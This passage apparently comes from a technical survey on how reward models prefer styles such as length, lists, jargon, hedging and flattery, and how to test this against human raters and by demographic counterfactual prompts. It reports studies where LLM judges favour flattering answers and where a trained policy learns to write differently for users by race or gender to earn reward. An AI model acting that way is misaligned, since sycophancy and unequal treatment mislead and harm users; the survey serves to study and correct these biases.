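| The same, trained on additional pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

Papers sometimes report different figures for the same reward model. The Hard accuracy of Internlm2-20b-reward is 50.7% in *RM-Bench* and 62.8% in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The Hard comparisons are still used, most recently in *BiasReducer* (2026), which evaluates its method on them and on a new set of real human votes that involves no rewriting.

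Hard accuracy alone is a poor measure of a style preference. A good answer wins a Hard comparison when the reward for being right exceeds the reward for the other answer's style. A reward model can raise its Hard accuracy by getting better at spotting errors, even if its preference for Markdown stays the same. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy is more informative, at least when neither is close to 100%. SOLAR-10.7B, a language model used as a reward model, had the highest Hard accuracy of the top 20 in 2024, 69.4%, but its Easy accuracy was only 57.5%. It seems to prefer the plainer or shorter answer, which is also a style preference.

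Attempts to remove a bias can raise a reward model's Hard accuracy while lowering its Easy accuracy. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a change in training that raised Hard accuracy from 42.4% to 52.6% and lowered Easy accuracy from 87.6% to 82.0%. According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), existing debiasing methods consistently have the same effect on RM-Bench.

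The styles in RM-Bench also differ in content. GPT-4o made the short answers by summarising the detailed ones. In the chat portion, good short answers average 40 tokens and bad detailed ones 406. A reward model that chooses the long answer may be responding to information that the short one lacks. Good answers to the safety prompts also drop from an average of 385 tokens with Markdown to 172 without, more than the loss of formatting symbols could plausibly explain.

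Liu and colleagues tested whether reward models that score higher on the benchmark produce better policies. Across four reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the trained policies' performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks (p = 0.07). The correlation for RewardBench, an older benchmark, was 0.21. With so few reward models, these results are only suggestive.

RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown, so a high score doesn't rule out other register preferences in a reward model. A tester has to look for other biases separately, as Fein and colleagues did with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 86.5% on RM-Bench Hard.

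### Contrastive explanations

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, use rewrites to explain a reward model's individual choices. They start with two responses to a prompt, one of which the model scores higher, and a list of 15 attributes that includes assertiveness, complexity, engagement and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in the responses, then rewrites the responses focusing on those words, making the higher-scoring one worse on that attribute or the lower-scoring one better.

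A rewrite is a counterfactual if it reverses the reward model's choice between two responses, and a semifactual if it doesn't. For example, making the chosen response less assertive is a counterfactual if the reward model then prefers the other one. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of pairs in which changing that attribute reverses the choice.

Jiang and colleagues tested three small reward models from OpenAssistant, two of which differ only in their training data. In one example, those two both preferred a response that declined to reveal private information about a phone number over one that tried to find the number's owner. The older model reversed its choice when a rewrite made the refusal less assertive, less relevant, or less appropriate. The newer one switched only when a rewrite affected the refusal's sensitivity or informativeness. Because both models originally preferred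 the same response, only the rewrites showed how much the older model's correct choice depended on manner.

More strangely, the newer reward model gave a higher reward to a refusal to help with betting on dog fights when the refusal was rewritten to be disrespectful to the user. Two reward models with 8 billion parameters also preferred some disrespectful rewrites.

A flip rate doesn't measure effect size, because it also depends on how close the two rewards in each pair are. If making a response less assertive lowers its reward by 0.3, the change reverses every choice with a gap of 0.2 and none with a gap of 1.0. The semifactual category also includes both rewrites that lowered the reward slightly and rewrites that raised it. Finally, the method compares rewritten responses with original ones, so the rewriter's habit of tidying up text can affect the result.

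He, Wu and colleagues (2026) guard against some of this in *RewardExplainer* by testing each attribute in both directions. They add it to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the reward, and remove it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower the reward. On FsfairX, the attributes chosen from Jiang and colleagues' list passed both tests 21% of the time, compared with 48% for explanations from a language model that He and colleagues trained to produce them.

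Requiring both changes screens out attributes that only seem to matter because the rewriter polishes everything, but it can also discard real preferences. Suppose an attribute adds 0.3 to the reward and the rewriter's polish adds 0.5. Rewriting a response to add the attribute raises the reward by 0.8, but rewriting it to remove the attribute also raises the reward, by 0.2, so the attribute fails the test. RATE would report 0.3, provided its assumptions hold. The contrastive methods are better suited to understanding particular choices and suggesting what to test, while RATE is better suited to measuring an average effect.

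### Register that carries content

All these experiments assume that the manner of a reply can change while its message stays the same. In research on the causal effects of texts, *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls this assumption separability, meaning that one feature can be changed without altering the others that affect the outcome. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) divides the assumption into two requirements. The other features must not completely determine the feature of interest, and they must not depend on it.

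Hedging can violate both. An honest writer hedges as much as the evidence requires. A hedge is also part of the claim, so no rewriter can produce hedged and unhedged versions that make the same claim. For example, deleting "it may be that" from the reply about yeast turns a possible cause into a certain one.

The examples of supposedly superficial changes in He and colleagues' paper have the same problem. A user asks what accuracy to expect from an updated model, and the original reply is "You can expect around 70% accuracy." One rewrite uses "may anticipate" and another "should expect", which differ slightly in strength. A third adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" that performance will stay close to the estimate. This is a new factual claim, though the paper presents it as a way to look credible. A user would want the figure if it were right, and a good reward model should penalise it if the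 policy made it up.

Jargon often adds precision. One of Reber and colleagues' samples is a technical description of the drug tirofiban, which "reversibly inhibits" a binding process. The plainer rewrite replaced this phrase with "stops", and when the rewriter made the text technical again, it restored "inhibits" but not "reversibly". Both texts that RATE compares lack this detail, so the loss doesn't bias the difference between them, but RATE then measures the effect of vaguer jargon than the original used.

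Even a rewrite meant to change only formality can change more than that. The survey *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) illustrates the change from formal to informal by turning "Please, let us know of your needs" into "What do you want?", which many people would find rude. The survey requires the content to stay similar "for some definition of 'similar'".

Sentiment is even harder to change while holding the content fixed. When asked to make a description of a university degree negative, GPT-4o changed what the degree "is able to" do to what it "is unable to" do. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the description positive again. RATE would count this as a large effect of sentiment, but the reward may have fallen only because the negative version was false.

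Attributes differ in how badly they suffer from this. *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets* (2021) distinguishes styles whose change adds or removes details, such as expert and lay language, from styles whose change keeps the details but alters the meaning, such as sentiment. Applied to register, the distinction gives a rough ranking:

| Attribute | What tends to change with it | How cleanly it varies |
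|---|---|---|
| Markdown symbols, contractions | Almost nothing, and a simple program can make the edit | Very cleanly |
| Formality, pet words | Length, politeness | Fairly cleanly |
| Lists or prose | Linking words such as "because", so some of the reasoning | Fairly cleanly |
| Verbosity | Amount of detail | Cleanly only if the extra words repeat what is there |
| Jargon | Precision | Poorly, unless an expert checks the pairs |
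| Warmth | Added sympathy, praise or reassurance | Depends on what the user asked for |
| Hedging | How probable the claim is | Poorly |
| Sentiment | The judgement itself | Hardly at all |

For attributes near the top, a tester can check the pairs by comparing the numbers, names, negations and modal verbs in the two versions and throwing out pairs where these differ. Babakov, Dale and colleagues (2023), in *Don't lose the message while paraphrasing*, point out that many uses of formality rewriting need to preserve factual details, and they built a set of matching formal and informal texts to measure whether the details survive. Repeating the test with another rewriter also helps.

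The checks needn't be perfect. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewritten pairs to calibrate LLM judges, proves that the error in its result is at most proportional to the ratio of the rewriter's mistakes to the intended signal. A tester can do a similar calculation for a register preference. Suppose formal versions score 0.4 higher on average, and an inspection finds that one in ten contains an extra fact that adds about 1.0 to its score. The extra facts then account for about 0.1 of the difference, which leaves about 0.3 for formality. If formal versions scored only 0.1 higher, the extra facts could explain the whole difference, and the tester would have no preference to report.

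Statistical adjustment can replace some of the rewriting. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) estimates the effect of one aspect of a text by adjusting for a numerical description of everything else in it. The description has to capture the rest of the text faithfully, but the more detailed it is, the harder it is to find texts that differ only in the aspect of interest, and no such texts exist if the content fully determines that aspect.

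Another reply is to make a narrower claim. Reber and colleagues accept that terms like "helpful" are ambiguous and treat the rewriting instruction as a way to make them precise. A finding such as "Adding hedging phrases to these answers lowers the reward by 0.3" is meaningful even if the phrases change the message. Showing that the reward model is biased also requires arguing that the hedges were appropriate.

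A better experiment for hedging varies the evidence as well. The tester writes some prompts with weak evidence and others with strong evidence, then scores a hedged and an unhedged answer to each. If hedging lowers the reward by 0.5 in both cases, the reward model penalizes the words whether or not they are warranted. If hedging gains 0.4 where the evidence is weak and loses 0.5 where it is strong, the reward model is responding to the evidence. An average over all the prompts would show only a slight penalty for hedging in this second case.

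Testers can study warmth in the same way, varying the user's request instead of the evidence. Reward models respond imperfectly to such requests. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models adapt to differing preferences, using 4,388 responses with controlled styles, and the best of 24 reward models chose correctly in 70% of pairs. A tester can score warm and neutral answers to prompts that ask for warmth, prompts that ask for a plain answer, and prompts that express no preference. If a reward model favours the warm answer even when the user asked for a plain one, its preference for warmth doesn't come from the request.

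## Comparing the reward model's choices with people's

Researchers usually decide whether a measured preference is a fault by showing people the same pairs and seeing which response they choose. Bharadwaj and colleagues made this comparison for five attributes: length, list structure, jargon, flattery (which they call sycophancy) and vagueness.

### Skew and miscalibration

Let Δᵢ be the reward of the version with more of the attribute minus the reward of the other version, for pair i of N. Let hᵢ be 1 if most human raters chose the version with more of the attribute, and 0 otherwise. The two measures are

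skew = (1/N) · Σ 1[Δᵢ > 0]

miscalibration = (1/N) · Σ |1[Δᵢ > 0] − hᵢ|

where 1[Δᵢ > 0] is 1 when the reward model favours the version with more of the attribute, and 0 otherwise. The average of the hᵢ is the human skew. Here is an invented set of ten pairs, each with a plain version and a version full of jargon, judged by three people:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
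| Reward gap (jargon minus plain) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Votes for jargon, out of 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward model and majority agree? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The reward model favours jargon in pairs 1 to 6, so its skew is 60%. The majority of people favour jargon in pairs 1, 2, 3 and 7, so the human skew is 40%. They disagree on four of the ten pairs, so the miscalibration is 40%. The skews differ by only 20 points because in pair 7 only the majority favours jargon, which offsets one of the three pairs where only the reward model does. The two skews can be equal even if the reward model and the majority disagree on every pair.

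Neither measure uses the size of the gap, so a reward model can appear more skewed than people even when it has learned their preferences exactly. If 60% of people would pick the formal version of any pair, such a model scores the formal version higher every time, so its skew is 100%.

A tester can avoid the problem by using the Bradley–Terry formula to turn each gap into a predicted probability, then comparing the average with the share of individual votes. In the invented set, the average prediction for jargon is 55%, and people gave it 43% of their votes. That difference is smaller than the skews suggest. When only skews are available, the clearest sign of a fault is that the reward model's skew and people's skew fall on opposite sides of 50%.

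### Results for five attributes

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, structure and jargon with 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbot answers. They tested flattery with 100 questions they generated to express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" They tested vagueness with 100 questions about research on language technology, most of them written by people. GPT-4o wrote the answers and rewrote each one twice, to cancel out side effects of the rewriting. Three people judged each pair of answers.

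The four reward models have between 2 and 27 billion parameters. All four learned from the same collection of preference data, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence. Averaged over models and attributes, the miscalibration was 39.4%:

| Attribute | Reward models' skew | Human skew | Miscalibration | Expected if choices were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% | about the same | 13–15% | 19% |
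| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | at most about 44% | 53% |
| Flattery | slightly below people's | about 50% | 40.6% | 50% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% | 49% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | over 50% | over 50% |

(The limit for length follows from the overall average and the other four rows.)

The last column helps interpret the others. If a reward model picks jargon in 47.5% of pairs and people pick it in 20.9%, and the two sets of choices are independent, they will differ in 0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209, or about 49% of pairs. A miscalibration just over 50% therefore means that the reward models' choices carried almost no information about which jargon people would accept, not that the models consistently favored what people disliked.

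The same calculation makes the good result for lists less impressive. Reward models and people both chose the list about nine times out of ten, and at those rates their choices would differ in only 19% of pairs even if they were unrelated. The reward models usually prefer lists, as people do, but the figures are little evidence of whether they can identify the unusual questions for which people want prose.

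Length is the most convincing failure, because the reward models preferred longer versions and people preferred shorter ones. People chose the longer version in about a third of pairs, while the reward models chose it in three fifths. Across all five attributes, having more of an attribute correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choice and −0.12 with the human choice.

The result for vagueness needs more caution. The questions required expertise, so three of the researchers judged the pairs themselves, knowing what the experiment was about. In the example they print, the specific answer is written in ordinary paragraphs, while the vague one is a series of eight labelled points. Reward models with such a strong preference for structure may have been responding partly to the layout.

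With 100 pairs per attribute, sampling error alone is about ten points either way on a percentage near 50. The results for length and jargon hold up despite this error, but the difference between 13% and 19% for lists may be due to chance.

### The same preferences in the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the reward models' training data to see where the preferences might have come from. When only one of the two answers was structured, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

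For lists, this is roughly what a reward model should have learned. A 65.5% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.64 in favour of structure, which is enough to decide most pairs with equal content. A skew of 89.5% could therefore arise even if the reward model learned the preference without exaggerating it.

Jargon is more puzzling, since raters slightly favoured it in the training data but rejected it in four-fifths of the new pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that jargon stood out more once it was the only difference. Another likely reason is confounding, because technical terms in ordinary answers often come with expert content, and raters may have been choosing the expertise. The rewriter added the terms without the expertise, to answers to everyday questions. A reward model trained on the original choices could not have learned that people would dislike jargon by itself.

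### When a language model stands in for people

Many audits use an LLM judge instead of people. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same pairs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The flattery was fairly mild, because the rewriter was instructed to validate the user's perspective without going over the top.

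This would distort an audit in a predictable direction. A reward model that picks flattery in 45% of pairs is about right compared with people, but looks 35 points too low compared with a judge that picks flattery in 80% of pairs. A developer who corrected the reward model toward the judge would be training it to prefer flattery.

Wang and colleagues' rule counts an attribute as a bias only if the judge prefers the version without it. An audit that followed this rule with any of these three judges would therefore never report flattery as a bias, even if the reward model favoured it in every pair.

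The three judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. A tester can check a judge by having people decide about 100 of the pairs for each attribute before leaving the rest to the judge. Agreement on one attribute doesn't guarantee agreement on another, since these judges also differed widely from people on length and vagueness.

LLM judges are more dependable on descriptive questions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), language model and human raters scored conversations for flattery on a scale from 1 to 9. The language model's scores correlated with the human scores at least as well as two humans' scores correlated with each other. A language model can apparently recognise flattery reliably and still favour it when choosing the better answer. An LLM judge is therefore a reasonable tool for checking that one version is more flattering than another, but a poor one for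 deciding whether the added flattery is good.

### Do people like the words that chatbots overuse?

Chatbots use some words, most famously "delve", far more than people do. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether human raters might be the cause. They first had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, from before and after training on human preferences, continue nearly 10,000 abstracts of medical papers. The earlier version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the later one 51.4 times. They then scored each word based on how much its frequency had risen.

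They then had the later version write 500 abstracts from each of 50 lists of keywords. They kept those between 90 and 110 words long and threw out any containing words, such as "delve", that raters might recognise as a sign of AI. From the rest they chose 30 pairs, each with one abstract containing many of the high-scoring words and one of almost equal length containing few.

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people in countries of the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there. Nine tenths were from Africa. Each person saw 20 of the pairs, mixed with checks on attention and language. Juzek and Ward excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing the attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings, about 135 for each pair.

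Raters chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. This is significant in a chi-square test (p < 0.01), but that test treats every rating as independent, and ratings by the same person or of the same pair tend to be similar. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for this, which gave the same estimate with a standard error of about 1.6 points. They tested that estimate against zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50%. The 95% interval runs from about 49% to 56%, so raters may have no preference.

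If raters do prefer the word-rich abstracts, the preference is tiny, equivalent to a reward gap of about 0.1. It also varies between pairs. Raters chose the word-rich abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, against 54.5% for the other pairs. The abstracts in a pair were also separate texts written from the same keywords, so they could differ in more than vocabulary.

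The experiment tested people, not a reward model. Because Juzek and Ward published their pairs, a tester can score them with a reward model and see whether its preference is similarly slight. A reward model that strongly favoured the word-rich abstracts would be exaggerating a very slight preference among its raters.

### How reliable the human standard is

Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited their raters in the United States and the United Kingdom, whereas Juzek and Ward looked for people similar to the workers who produce training data. These groups may prefer different styles of English. Juzek and Ward point out that complaints about words like "delve" come mostly from the Global North. A panel in London could therefore object to a reward model that has accurately learned what raters in Nairobi prefer.

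How raters are asked also matters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far the answers in three datasets agreed with the user. For each dataset, it took the share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they chose the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers imagine that they wrote the request, and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote. It was 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries to study differences in values. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. An auditor could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same reward model, depending on which of these two datasets served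 as the human standard.

The majority vote of three raters per pair is a weak guide to what most people would choose. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three raters choosing at random would score 75% on average. The actual raters scored 85.7% on vagueness, 80.7% on structure and 77.3% on jargon, but only 74.1% on flattery and 71.9% on length. For flattery and length, the majority's choice on any single pair is close to random.

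Noise of this kind inflates miscalibration. If 60% of people prefer one version in each pair, most members of a three-person panel will prefer the other version 35% of the time, so even a reward model that always picks the version most people prefer will have a miscalibration of 35%. With 15 raters per pair that falls to 21%, and with 135, as in Juzek and Ward's experiment, to about 1%. Noise affects skew less, because errors on individual pairs partly cancel in the total. The finding that people tend to prefer shorter answers is therefore more reliable than the list of pairs on which the reward models got length "wrong".

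Adding more raters would not remove real differences in taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several judgements per pair and found that raters favoured different answers in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They read samples of these pairs and attributed much of the disagreement to register. Verbosity played a part in about 40% of the sampled pairs and format in 20% to 32%. A majority label records one answer in such a pair as the preferred one, even though the raters disagreed.

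Reward models trained on these labels can strongly favour one response even when most people call the pair a tie. Zhang and colleagues tested the largest of the four reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' comparison. On pairs where raters agreed on a winner, the model gave its higher-scoring response an average 84% chance of being chosen. On pairs that most raters called a tie, the figure was still 76%, when 50% would have been right. Skew and miscalibration can't detect this overconfidence, which is another reason to compare predicted probabilities with vote shares.

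Raters often decide without reading everything. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text so that 300 raters had to uncover it with the mouse. Raters tended to skip the later parts of answers and reread something in only about half of the trials. Those who reread agreed with one another more. A rater can see formality or a list in the first two lines but may miss a mistake in the last, so hurried raters probably give register more weight than they would on reflection.

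Choices between similar answers are also unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements after three days. They chose the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. In most counterfactual pairs for register, people would presumably call one answer only slightly better, since both are meant to have the same content.

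Requiring raters to justify every choice in detail, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, may not help much. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between chatbot answers. In a fifth of the trials, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. The participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some wrote specific praise for the answer they had rejected. A better check is to repeat some pairs later with the positions reversed and report how often each rater makes the same choice.

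Even a careful, representative panel can prefer something harmful, such as flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read advice about an invented dispute and answered as if they were the person asking. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both, people rated the flattering advice about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the system again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

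The raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose flattery only half the time, but they were reading replies to a stranger's opinion. The difference may arise because people enjoy flattery more when it is aimed at them. If so, a panel of bystanders will underestimate how much users like a flattering chatbot, while users asked to judge for themselves would approve a reward model that makes the chatbot worse for them.

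### Writing the standard down

The alternative is to decide in advance what the product should do and test the reward model against that. AI companies already publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. For register, OpenAI describes a warm and empathetic default style, along with guidance on formatting. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists its rules against sycophancy and in favour of expressing uncertainty.

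A written rule can take precedence over raters' preferences. If the rule forbids flattery, a reward model that favours flattery fails, however many people enjoy it. A written rule also gives the auditor something specific to test. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a procedure for finished models in which one language model writes prompts to test each statement of a specification and another judges whether the responses comply. To test a reward model, the auditor would instead write pairs of answers in which only one follows the statement, and check that it gets the higher reward.

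The weakness is that someone has to interpret the words. A "warm" reply to a user with a bad business plan could be kind criticism or empty encouragement, and a rule against sycophancy doesn't settle where the line between them is. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three language models checked 5,000 responses against OpenAI's specification. One flagged 48.1% as problematic, and the other two flagged about 36%. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most of the disagreements came from different readings of the principles.

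More detailed criteria don't necessarily solve this. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The lawyers picked the better of two documents 66.9% of the time when they chose between them directly, but when they scored documents against a checklist written by experts, the better one came out ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Scoring also took more than twice as long. When two documents were compared on a single criterion, they got the same score about three quarters of the time.

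Length complicates the lawyers' direct choices, however, because the better documents were usually longer. When Yang and colleagues reversed which document was longer, they estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that part, the lawyers would have picked the better document about 56% of the time, little more than with the checklist. Some of the extra length may have reflected real quality, since thorough legal work takes space.

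A language model that writes the criteria can also build the fault into them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus for grading criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning flattery. The criteria it wrote for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They had picked values likely to cause this, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show that someone needs to read the criteria before using them. No list of rules covers every case, so Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies mostly on explaining priorities and leaves much to the model's judgement.

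For most register preferences, a developer probably needs both kinds of standard. Whether answers should use lists or plain sentences is largely a matter of taste, so a large panel of likely users should decide. For flattery and for hedging in medical answers, a written rule should decide, because users can be wrong about what is good for them. The rule should come with example pairs that show where it applies, and people should agree on those examples before anyone scores the reward model. An LLM judge can then measure how much flattery or hedging thousands of pairs contain, without deciding how much they should contain.

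## Experiments that change the user's prompt or the dialect

A reward model could favour warm replies to women and brisk replies to men. A test that only rewrites responses might miss this, because the two preferences can cancel in the average. Counterfactual prompts can reveal it. These are pairs of user messages that make the same request but differ in one respect, such as the user's gender or dialect.

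### Crossing two prompts with two replies

A valid test needs two versions of the reply as well as two versions of the prompt. Comparing one reply's scores under both prompts means little, because each prompt can have its own zero point.

Suppose a user who has just lost a job asks for help with a budget, and mentions being a woman in one version and a man in the other. The tester writes a warm reply and a plain list that give the same advice. These scores are invented:

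| | Warm reply | Plain list | Warm minus plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's prompt | 4.1 | 3.5 | +0.6 |
| Man's prompt | 5.2 | 5.4 | −0.2 |

Comparisons within a row are safe. The warm reply wins by 0.6 for the woman and loses by 0.2 for the man. The difference between those two gaps, 0.8, measures how much the reward model's preference for warmth depends on the user's gender. With prompts A and B and replies y₁ and y₂:

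dependence on the user = [r(A, y₁) − r(A, y₂)] − [r(B, y₁) − r(B, y₂)]

Subtracting two scores for the same prompt, as each pair of brackets does, cancels that prompt's constant. The constants don't cancel when the tester compares scores down a column, because those scores come from different prompts, so the higher scores in the man's row aren't evidence of favouritism.

Training would not average the two gaps, because the policy learns what to write for each prompt. If the reference policy writes both replies equally often and β is 0.1, the idealised best policy writes the warm reply 99.8% of the time for the woman and 12% of the time for the man. The average gap, 0.2, hides this difference because it looks like only a mild preference for warmth.

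A tester should average over many requests, since adding almost any sentence to a prompt may shift the gap a little. The tester should also include control pairs that differ in something irrelevant, such as whether the user is left-handed. If left-handedness shifts the gap as much as gender does, the reward model is probably just unstable.

### Race and gender in the prompt

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built 2,582 pairs of prompts, of which 1,636 differ in race (Black or white) and 946 in gender (female or male). Most of the requests came from public datasets of chatbot conversations and health questions. A language model, Kimi K2.5, identified the person each prompt was about. If the prompt already gave that person's race or gender, Kimi swapped it, and otherwise it added a short description. A second language model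 checked that both versions made sense and gave each pair one of three labels, following a policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts:

| Label | Pairs | What the two replies should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give the same advice in the same tone | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Differ, because the correct answer differs | Notable female or male filmmakers |
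| Agnostic | 466 | Either is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

A small language model wrote 16 replies to each prompt in the invariant pairs, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored every reply under both versions of the prompt. The analysis kept only replies that the word-swapping rule for race or gender left unchanged, so the reply text was identical under both prompts. The same reply scored higher under the white prompt 69% of the time and under the male prompt 74% of the time.

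Those percentages compare scores across prompts, so they could reflect an arbitrary constant. Demir and colleagues separated the constant from the rest by checking which prompt each reply was originally written for:

| | Extra reward under the white or male prompt, for replies written for that prompt | The same, for replies written for the Black or female prompt | Average of the two | Half the difference |
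|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.331 | 0.153 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Gender | 0.379 | 0.088 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

If changing the prompt shifted every reply's score by the same constant, the first two columns would be equal. Their average estimates this constant, which has no effect on training that compares replies to the same prompt but would matter to a developer who ranked replies to different prompts in one pool. Half the difference between the columns is the average advantage a reply has under the prompt it was written for. This is the same calculation as in the crossed design, except that the difference between the gaps is divided by two.

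An advantage of 0.15 corresponds to only a 54% chance of winning a comparison. It may also come from content as much as register, because nobody rewrote the replies to differ only in tone. But the advantage grew during training. Demir and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on conversations that mention no people, then trained it on the invariant pairs for 1,000 steps. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of replies to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction removes the prompt constant but keeps any preference among the replies. The division can magnify a small preference, because it gives every group about the same spread even when the rewards barely differ.

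The policy became more helpful, but it treated matched users less alike. Three LLM judges rated whether the reply's substance, its tone and the user's assumed ability would stay the same if the user belonged to the other group, and whether the reply made uninvited comments about race or gender. Ratings fell on all four criteria. The tone criterion covers warmth, formality, directness and hedging, so at least some of the change was in register.

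Demir and colleagues also found the split in the reward model's scores. Under each prompt, they compared the rewards for replies the policy wrote for that person with the rewards for replies it wrote for the other person, after swapping words such as "she" and "he". The two sets earned nearly the same rewards before training and clearly different ones afterwards. The policy had learned to write differently for each group, in ways that earned more reward only under that group's prompt.

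Their proposed objective adds a penalty for this separation:

penalty = ½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

Here x and x′ are the two prompts, y and y′ are the policy's replies to them, E is an average over replies, and τ is a fixed rule that swaps words for race or gender. Both averages in each bracket use the same prompt, so the constants cancel. They don't cancel in a simpler penalty on the difference between E[r(x, y)] and E[r(x′, y′)], which could push the policy to treat two users differently just to offset an arbitrary constant. Another option is to average each reply's reward under the two prompts, but then a reply with rewards of 10 and 2 beats one with rewards of 5 and 5.

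With the penalty, the policy earned about as much reward on held-out prompts as without it, and the judges rated it highest. But the penalty only slowed the separation. After training, replies written for a group still scored 0.41 to 0.97 higher than the swapped replies, compared with an average of 0.09 to 0.15 before training. This comparison is rough because the earlier figures leave out replies that mention race or gender. The reward model never changed, so it kept rewarding the differences that the penalty discouraged.

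Demir and colleagues also tried making the policy's word-by-word predictions similar under both prompts. The method did well on multiple-choice and yes/no tests of fairness but much less well on free-form replies, so a developer can't rely on such tests to rule out differences in register. The study used one reward model and one small policy, and its two contrasts leave out most ways users differ.

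### A cue attached to the response

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put the demographic cue in front of the response instead. They took two identical responses to a prompt, prefixed one with "I am a woman." and the other with "I am a man." or nothing, and recorded which scored higher. Because both responses have the same prompt, any constant the prompt adds to their scores cancels in the comparison.

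They trained the reward models themselves. One of these started from Llama 2 7B and learned from upvotes on Reddit's legal advice forum:

| Comparison between identical responses | How often the first one wins |
|---|---|
| "I am a woman." against no prefix | 98.8% |
| "I am a woman." against "I am a man." | 90.5% |
| "I am black." against no prefix | 99.4% |
| "I am black." against "I am white." | 79.4% |

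The comparisons between two prefixes are easier to interpret than those with no prefix, where the extra sentence might matter whatever it says. Win rates don't measure the size of a preference, so Kumar and colleagues measured how often the prefix overrode the quality of the answer. Without prefixes, the reward model picked the answer with more upvotes 79% of the time. When only the worse answer began with "I am a woman.", that fell to 61%. A reward model trained on a forum about human resources picked the better answer 47% of the time, which is worse than chance, when the better answer began with "I am a man." and the worse one with "I am a woman."

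The direction of the preference depended on the training data. Reward models trained on Reddit forums scored "I am a woman." above both alternatives. Those trained on HH-RLHF, where language models wrote the responses, scored responses with no prefix highest and tended to score "I am white." above "I am black." The underlying language models had different preferences before this training, but the reward models built on them mostly had similar ones afterwards, which suggests that the preference data was the main source.

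Kumar and colleagues then retrained the Llama 2 reward model on copies of the data with random prefixes. This nearly eliminated the preferences between prefixes, but the retrained versions markedly favoured responses with no prefix. That preference would be fine for a chatbot, which has no reason to claim a gender.

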